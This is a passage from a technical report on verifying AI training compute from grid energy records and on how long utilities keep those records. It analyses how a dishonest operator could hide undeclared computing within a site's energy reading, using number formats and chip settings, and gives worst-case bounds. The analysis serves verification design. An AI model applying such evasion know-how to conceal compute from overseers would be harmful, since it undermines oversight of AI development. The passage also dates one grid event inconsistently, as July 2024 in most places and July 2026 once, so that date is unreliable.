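That is about twice the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The order, which is no longer in force, required American developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the estimated rate, the site would perform 10²⁶ operations in 43 days.

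### How wide is the range?

The table changes one input at a time and then all three together.

| Input | Low and high values | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilisation | 20% to 56% | 1.1 to 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Overhead | 2.5 to 1.83 | 1.8 to 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip | A100 to GB200 | 1.2 to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| All three | | 0.5 to 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

Utilisation varies a lot. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20 percent for training across NVIDIA's clusters over two weeks, while *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56 percent for training on H100s. Results for the B300, a newer NVIDIA chip, also vary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an average of 18 percent, measured against a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports 858 trillion useful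 operations a second, or about 38 percent of the same peak. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The high overhead figure follows from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which attributes about 40 percent of the power in AI data centers to GPUs. The low figure combines Morrison and colleagues' 1.74 with a PUE of 1.05.

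The low estimate assumes the chips are A100s at 400 watts and 312 trillion operations a second each. The high estimate uses the GB200's peak of 2,500 trillion operations a second per GPU, from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), and assumes that each GPU draws 1,200 watts.

Depending on these inputs, the site could take anywhere from 18 days to six months to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the analyst knows the chips are H100s, the 90-day range narrows to 0.9–3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The revenue meter's error is typically below 1 percent, which hardly matters by comparison. The analyst would, however, have to add any power the site generated itself.

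Energy data are better at ruling out large runs than at confirming them. Even at peak speed and with no overhead, H100s drawing 700 watts would need about 20 GWh to perform 10²⁶ operations in a 16-bit format, or about 10 GWh in an 8-bit one. A site with H100s that used only 2 GWh over 90 days, an average of about 1 MW, almost certainly didn't perform 10²⁶ operations in that time.

### Comparison with real training runs

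Two published training runs give results close to the base case. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model's main training stage used 5.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so that stage needed about 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or 1.1 × 10²⁴, operations.

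Morrison and colleagues estimate that it used 1,423 MWh. At the same efficiency, 216 GWh would give 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, about a quarter below the base case. This comparison doesn't test the overhead figure, because they calculated the site's energy by multiplying GPU readings by the same 2.09.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter Swiss model whose training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 5 GWh, counting only the modules that contain the GPUs. At the same ratio, 216 GWh would correspond to 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations with no further overhead, or 1.4 × 10²⁶ with the full overhead multiplier of 2.09. The right figure is probably in between, because the modules also contain CPUs, which the multiplier would count again. The 5 GWh is itself an estimate that assumes each module draws 560 watts.

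### Which operations count?

The estimate covers only the operations that the model mathematically requires. GPUs often repeat some calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A legal limit would need to specify which count applies.

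An honest operator can also get its numbers wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs with a reported utilisation of 54 percent. Counters inside the chips measured 26 percent. The reported figure was too high because the software had miscounted the operations the model needed.

The threshold in the executive order applied to individual models, but a site's metered energy covers everything it ran. Morrison and colleagues found that 82 percent of the GPU time spent developing Olmo 3 went to experiments, failed runs and other work besides the final training runs. If the same were true at the 100 MW site, only about 3.7 × 10²⁵ of its 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations would have gone into final runs, well below the threshold.

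### Why equal energy can mean unequal computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a similar calculation as a way to check compliance with a treaty, but warns that a chip's energy efficiency isn't straightforward to determine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how much this matters if the operator is dishonest. They start from a simple model of a chip's power:

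power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead power

Here overhead power is whatever the chip and its supporting equipment use apart from the arithmetic. A meter measures only the total, and the energy per operation depends on several things:

- **Number format.** Longer numbers need more circuitry. On an A100, 32-bit arithmetic took about 13.5 times as much energy per operation as 8-bit arithmetic under otherwise similar conditions.
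- **Data.** Circuits use energy when bits switch between 0 and 1, so the same calculation takes more energy with some values than with others. The difference was a factor of up to about 1.9.
- **Chip settings.** Energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, which the chip adjusts along with its clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the clock, so they estimated this factor at about 1.5 instead of measuring it.

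Even within one 16-bit format, the A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

In an invented example, two jobs each run for an hour on identical chips:

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | 2 picojoules | 1 picojoule |
| Operations per second | 100 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Power for arithmetic | 200 watts | 200 watts |
| Overhead power | 80 watts | 80 watts |
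| Total power | 280 watts | 280 watts |
| Operations in an hour | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |

Both jobs use 0.28 kWh, but job B does twice as much computing. A more accurate meter wouldn't help to tell them apart.

Ordinary training can produce an even larger mismatch. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) measured power and utilisation in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. When the GPUs processed 128 training examples at a time, utilisation was 28 to 44 percent. With one example at a time, utilisation fell below 1.3 percent, but power was still about 60 percent of its level with 128. The chips probably spent most of their time moving data instead of calculating.

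Enskat and Wiesner could predict a GPU's power from its utilisation to within about 1 percent, but only after calibrating separately for each chip, number format and number of examples processed at once. With one calibration per chip, the typical error was around 10 percent. Someone estimating computing from power would need the same details from the operator.

### How much computing could go undeclared?

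Kimpson and colleagues consider an operator that declares some work and may also be running more. They use the symbol β for the amount of extra computing that a verifier can't exclude:

β = largest undeclared computing consistent with the energy reading / most computing the chip could do in that time in the declared number format

If a chip could perform 1,000 units of work in a day and β is 0.1, the reading can't exclude 100 undeclared units.

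Energy and time both limit β. The energy used by any extra work must fit within the verifier's uncertainty about how much energy the declared work and the overhead used, and the extra work must fit in the time that the declared work leaves free.

From measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated a worst case of β = 1.16, which occurs when the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity. β can exceed 1 because the A100's published peak speed is twice as high in an 8-bit format as in the declared 16-bit one. Running 8-bit work in the remaining 58 percent of the time could therefore add 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

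That is an upper limit. The calculation uses the least favourable value for every unknown quantity at once, and nobody has shown that a real workload could combine them all. With the speeds the GPU reached in the tests, the worst case falls to 0.91.

Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of workloads that used the same total energy, although one did more computing than the other. The largest difference was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 if the verifier knows only the power and the number format of the declared work.

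At full speed, the H100s in the 100 MW example could perform 5.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If a β of 0.41 applied to the whole site, the energy reading couldn't rule out 2.2 × 10²⁶ undeclared operations, about twice the former American threshold. This estimate only illustrates the scale, because Kimpson and colleagues don't calculate β for a whole data center.

### What extra information would help?

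A verifier who knew more about the work and the chips could greatly reduce β. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy needed for the declared work, from running it again with known chip settings | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work resembles AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
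| The chips were active throughout, which narrows the range of possible overhead | 0.059 |

To rerun the declared work, the verifier would need the operator's software and data, and suitable hardware. It would also need to know the original chips' clock speed and voltage, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method of observing these is ready for use. Without that information, β stays at about 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's hardware uses almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. A larger mismatch, which might occur between different manufacturers' chips, would raise β to about 0.54.

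The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about how much energy each operation uses in work the verifier can't see. Kimpson and colleagues measured part of a real language model in two configurations and found that it used about five times as much energy per operation as the least energy-intensive arithmetic the chip could do. That arithmetic did nothing useful, so excluding it is reasonable. But other useful work might need less energy per operation than the two configurations tested.

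Even a β of 0.059 would allow about 3 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations at the 100 MW site. A direct, trustworthy measurement of the overhead could halve β again, to about 0.03.

### From one GPU to a data center

All these values of β assume a perfect meter that nobody can tamper with. They also assume that the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm. If the operator declared work that it never did, it could have used the energy attributed to that work for something else.

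The measurements come from a single chip model, the A100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Results from four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 percent, but newer chips could behave differently. Kimpson and colleagues also measured energy with a sensor inside the GPU. A reading from a meter at the delivery point would include the energy used for cooling and lost in conversion for thousands of GPUs, which would add to the uncertainty about overhead.

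However, they used only the total energy and ignored how power changed over time. Chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily, so a detailed power trace might rule out some explanations that fit the total. Even so, the rhythm of a training run in that trace wouldn't be enough to determine the number of operations.

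## Who holds these records, and for how long?

Utilities, transmission owners and grid operators hold most of these records, and the most detailed ones can be lost first. NERC's standard for disturbance recorders covers only selected locations and requires owners to keep recordings retrievable for only ten days. Companies generally keep energy totals much longer because they need them for billing, but these totals can't show the timing of a training run's iterations.

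### The holders

The utility, or an agent that reads the revenue meter for it, holds the interval data. The grid operator may have a copy for settling the wholesale market, but PJM relies on its members' data and may not have readings for individual data centers.

The utility or transmission owner sends SCADA readings to the RTO, and each can keep its own history. If the transmission owner scans a site every four seconds and the RTO every ten, the owner collects 2.5 times as many readings.

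A draft rule from ERCOT (2014) let owners send PMU data to a central computer or store it locally. The link to the central computer had to work 99 percent of the time, which allowed about 88 hours of outages a year.

NERC's disturbance-monitoring standard, PRC-002-5, sets the minimum retention period for many PMU and waveform recordings. Québec's reliability coordinator (Coordonnateur de la fiabilité) reproduced the standard in a February 2026 filing, *Normes de fiabilité et leur annexe Québec*.

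The data center's operator holds the logs from its batteries, generators, cooling and computers. These are the only records here that could directly show which jobs ran, but they belong to the company under investigation. Uptime Institute, an industry adviser, recommends in *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026) that operators keep data from grid events for at least three years.

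| Record | Main holder | Usual resolution | Retention | Who receives a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval data | Utility or its meter agent | 15 minutes or an hour | At least 45 days inside the meters that ERCOT reads; billing copies usually last longer | Electricity supplier, and often the grid operator |
| SCADA history | Utility, transmission owner and RTO | 1 to 10 seconds, sometimes coarser in the archive | Varies by company; PRC-002-5 sets no period | RTO, in real time |
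| PMU and similar continuous recordings | Transmission or generator owner, sometimes the grid operator | 30 or more values a second | At least 10 days where PRC-002-5 applies | Grid operator in some regions; NERC on request |
| Waveform files | Transmission or generator owner | 960 or more samples a second, for half a second or longer | At least 10 days where PRC-002-5 applies | NERC on request |
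| Data center's own logs | Data center operator | Varies by system | Mostly the operator's choice | Usually nobody |

FERC's record-keeping rules, RTO manuals and state metering rules can set other retention periods for billing and operating records. An investigator would have to check the rules for each utility.

### What the ten-day rule covers

PRC-002-5 covers three kinds of device:

- Sequence-of-events recorders log when circuit breakers open and close.
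- Fault recorders save short waveform files.
- Dynamic disturbance recorders, which can be PMUs, measure voltage, current, power and frequency at least 30 times a second.

The clocks that timestamp these records must all be accurate to within two milliseconds, so the records can show which of two breakers opened first even when SCADA data can't.

The standard applies to transmission owners, generator owners and reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a wide region. It doesn't apply to data centers. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-002-5* (2023), reliability coordinators choose the sites for dynamic recorders because they have the best view of the wider grid.

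The required locations for dynamic recorders include large generators and equipment that limits how much power the grid can carry safely. A region also needs at least one recording point for every 3,000 MW of peak demand, or about 50 if it peaks at 150,000 MW. None of these criteria depends on the size of a customer's load, so a 1,000 MW campus could have no dynamic recorder at its substation if the location doesn't qualify for another reason.

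Where the standard does apply, the owner must be able to retrieve a recording for ten calendar days, including the day it was made, so a recording from 1 March must be retrievable through 10 March. If NERC, one of its regional bodies or the reliability coordinator asks for the recording by then, the owner normally has 30 days to supply it. The standard does not give outside verifiers a right to request recordings.

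Recordings can also be missing because a device has failed. The owner has 90 days to restore it or submit a repair plan, and an entire training run could go unrecorded in that time.

PRC-002-5 also sets retention periods of three and five years, but these apply to evidence that the owner complied with the standard, not to the recordings themselves. For example, the owner can show that a recorder takes 30 readings a second by keeping the device's specifications for three years. An investigator who arrives in the third year may therefore find that the owner has kept the specifications but deleted all the measurements.

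In practice, companies often keep data for longer than ten days. Dominion's engineers had about a year of PMU data when they studied the 100 MW site in Virginia. NERC published millisecond timings of the July 2024 load transfer six months after it happened. But engineers had a reason to save those recordings, and nobody would have that reason after a training run that caused no trouble on the grid.

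### How detail gets lost

Some data are never recorded because nothing triggers the recorder. PRC-002-5 requires fault recorders to respond to excess current in the neutral and to either low voltage or excess current on a phase. A training run on a healthy grid would normally cause none of these. If a fault did trigger the recorder during a run, the standard would require a file of only 30 grid cycles, or half a second, which is shorter than most training iterations.

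Dynamic recorders must now run continuously, but the standard makes an exception for equipment that dates from before July 2016 in the United States and can't do so. These older devices need only one of three triggers:

- **Frequency.** On the eastern grid, the recorder starts when frequency falls below 59.75 Hz or rises above 61 Hz.
- **Rate of change.** The recorder starts when frequency moves unusually fast.
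- **Low voltage.** The recorder starts when voltage stays low for five seconds.

During the July 2026 load transfer, frequency peaked at about 60.09 Hz and protection cleared each fault in 50 milliseconds or less. A recorder with only the frequency or low-voltage trigger would probably have missed the event.

A recorder can also miss faults that come in rapid succession. GE's *DR60*, the manual for a versatile grid recorder, describes a limiter for bursts of triggers, which stops them from filling the memory. On a strict setting, such a limiter could have skipped some of the six faults in July 2024, perhaps including the crucial third.

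To save space, archive software may also discard readings that lie close to a straight line between their neighbours. If a site's load rises steadily from 200 to 350 MW over 15 minutes, the software might keep only the two end points. With a tolerance of 5 MW, it would also discard a 4 MW wobble along the way, even if the wobble had exceeded the RTU's deadband.

Downsampling replaces many readings with a few. Suppose a checkpoint cuts a site's load from 500 to 50 MW for 30 seconds, and the company later reduces its four-second SCADA data to five-minute values:

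| What the archive keeps | What an investigator sees |
|---|---|
| Every four-second reading | Seven or eight readings at 50 MW |
| One reading every five minutes | A 10 percent chance of seeing the drop at all |
| The five-minute average | 455 MW |
| The minimum, maximum and average | 50, 500 and 455 MW |

GE's recorder has a trend function that keeps the minimum, maximum and average. If these were 50, 500 and 455 over five minutes, and the load had only two levels, it was at the lower level for (500 − 455)/(500 − 50), or 10 percent, of the time. The three values couldn't show whether the load dropped once for 30 seconds or three times for ten seconds each.

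Downsampling PMU data to one average a second would erase a 1 Hz training cycle completely.

Recorders with limited memory overwrite their oldest data. This does little harm if the recorder is a revenue meter whose readings the utility has already collected, but it may destroy the only copy of a fault recorder's data if nobody has downloaded it.

### How much storage would a year of data need?

The storage needed for one site is:

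storage = readings × values per reading × bytes per value

The table assumes four bytes per value and no compression. Time stamps would add at most half as much again.

| Data | Values in each reading | Readings a year | Storage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute meter totals | 4: real and reactive energy in each direction | 35,040 | 0.56 megabytes (MB) |
| SCADA every 4 seconds | 4: real power, reactive power, voltage and breaker position | 7.9 million | 126 MB |
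| PMU, 30 reports a second | 14: size and angle of three voltages and three currents, plus frequency and its rate of change | 946 million | 53 GB |
| Waveforms, 960 samples a second | 6: three voltages and three currents | 30 billion | 727 GB |
| Waveforms, 10,000 samples a second | 6: three voltages and three currents | 315 billion | 7.6 TB |

Five years of PMU data from one site would take up 265 GB, which fits on a laptop. Storage costs are therefore a poor reason to delete a data center's PMU data after ten days. Storage costs matter more for waveforms from a whole network, which would fill about 1,400 TB a year at the rate in Dominion's trial.

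### New recorders at data centers

NERC's Level 3 alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (May 2026), advises transmission owners to install recorders that capture how data centers behave during disturbances. The recorders should run continuously at a lower resolution and save more detailed data when triggered. A transmission owner can install its own device, work with the customer to install one, or get access to the customer's existing recorder.

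The alert leaves the retention period, sampling rate and triggers to be decided for each facility. Transmission owners had until 3 August to tell NERC whether their recorders already met the alert's advice and, if not, whether they planned to change them. NERC will give FERC an anonymised summary of the answers, so it may not show which data centers have recorders.

Uptime Institute reports that the preliminary draft of NERC's proposed standards for computational loads required data to be retrievable for 20 calendar days, which is twice as long as PRC-002-5 requires. NERC (2026) listed the recorder rules as CLE-003 in its July slides, and they later became CLO-003.

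Under the August draft that Meier describes, the owner of the main transformer must have fault recorders and dynamic recorders that cover all three phases, and must supply the data on request. If the data center owns the transformer, it would therefore hold the main recordings of its own load. The data center must also record the operation of its own circuit breakers.

According to *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), the proposed threshold of 50 MW and 100 kV would cover about 68,200 MW, or 86 percent, of the 79,500 MW of data-center load expected by the end of 2027.

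The version NERC filed in November may set a retention period different from the 20 days in the preliminary draft. In August, Brinckman estimated that FERC would approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027.

The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) dates PJM's ride-through filing to 16 November but gives no retention period for recordings.

Grid companies told NERC that they had too little recording equipment. Aaron Tinjum of the Data Center Coalition later told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect the limits of data center equipment and not "single out one industry or end-use of electricity for disparate treatment".

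These positions don't directly conflict over retention. Tinjum was commenting on NERC's guidance as a whole, and the grid companies were describing gaps in their monitoring. A dispute over recorders seems more likely to be about who pays for them and who controls the data. Keeping recordings longer could even help a data center show that it didn't cause a disturbance.

### What could an investigator still obtain?

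Suppose a campus with its own grid connection trains a model at a steady 200 MW for 60 days, from 3 April to 1 June. Its load swings at 0.8 Hz. The transmission owner has a dynamic recorder on the line to the campus and keeps the recorder's data for only the required ten days. It has also collected the usual SCADA readings. The investigator has legal authority to request all the records.

**One week later**, on 8 June, the recorder's data go back to 30 May. They include the last three days of training, or about 207,000 cycles, which is plenty for the detector that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested in simulations. The owner could delete the last of this evidence after 10 June, so the investigator should immediately ask the owner to preserve it.

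The utility should have interval data for the whole run. If the revenue meter holds 45 days of readings, the investigator can check the utility's copy against the meter for the last 38 days. The SCADA history is probably still available at full resolution. If the operator cooperates, its logs could show which jobs ran.

One year later, the interval data would probably still show when the increase started and ended, to within 15 minutes, and the total consumption of 288,000 MWh. The SCADA history might show pauses and ramps, depending on how much detail the companies kept. The PMU data would be gone unless someone had saved a copy. Compliance documents should still show whether there was a suitable recorder and how it was set up.

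The proposed NERC standards could add one more record. The August draft would require data centers to update grid planners at least every 13 months on the expected use of their computers, Meier reports. An investigator could compare these updates with the data center's load, although the updates wouldn't identify individual training runs.

**Five years later**, the investigator might have only monthly bills. If the site drew 200 MW for 28 days in April and nothing on the other two, that month's bill would show 134,400 MWh. A steady draw of about 187 MW all month would give the same total, so the bill alone couldn't show when the run began. EIA's hourly demand data would still be public, but the campus would be hard to pick out in a large balancing area. The investigator could recover the training cadence only if someone had deliberately saved the recordings, and could find evidence of the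 jobs only if the operator had kept its logs.
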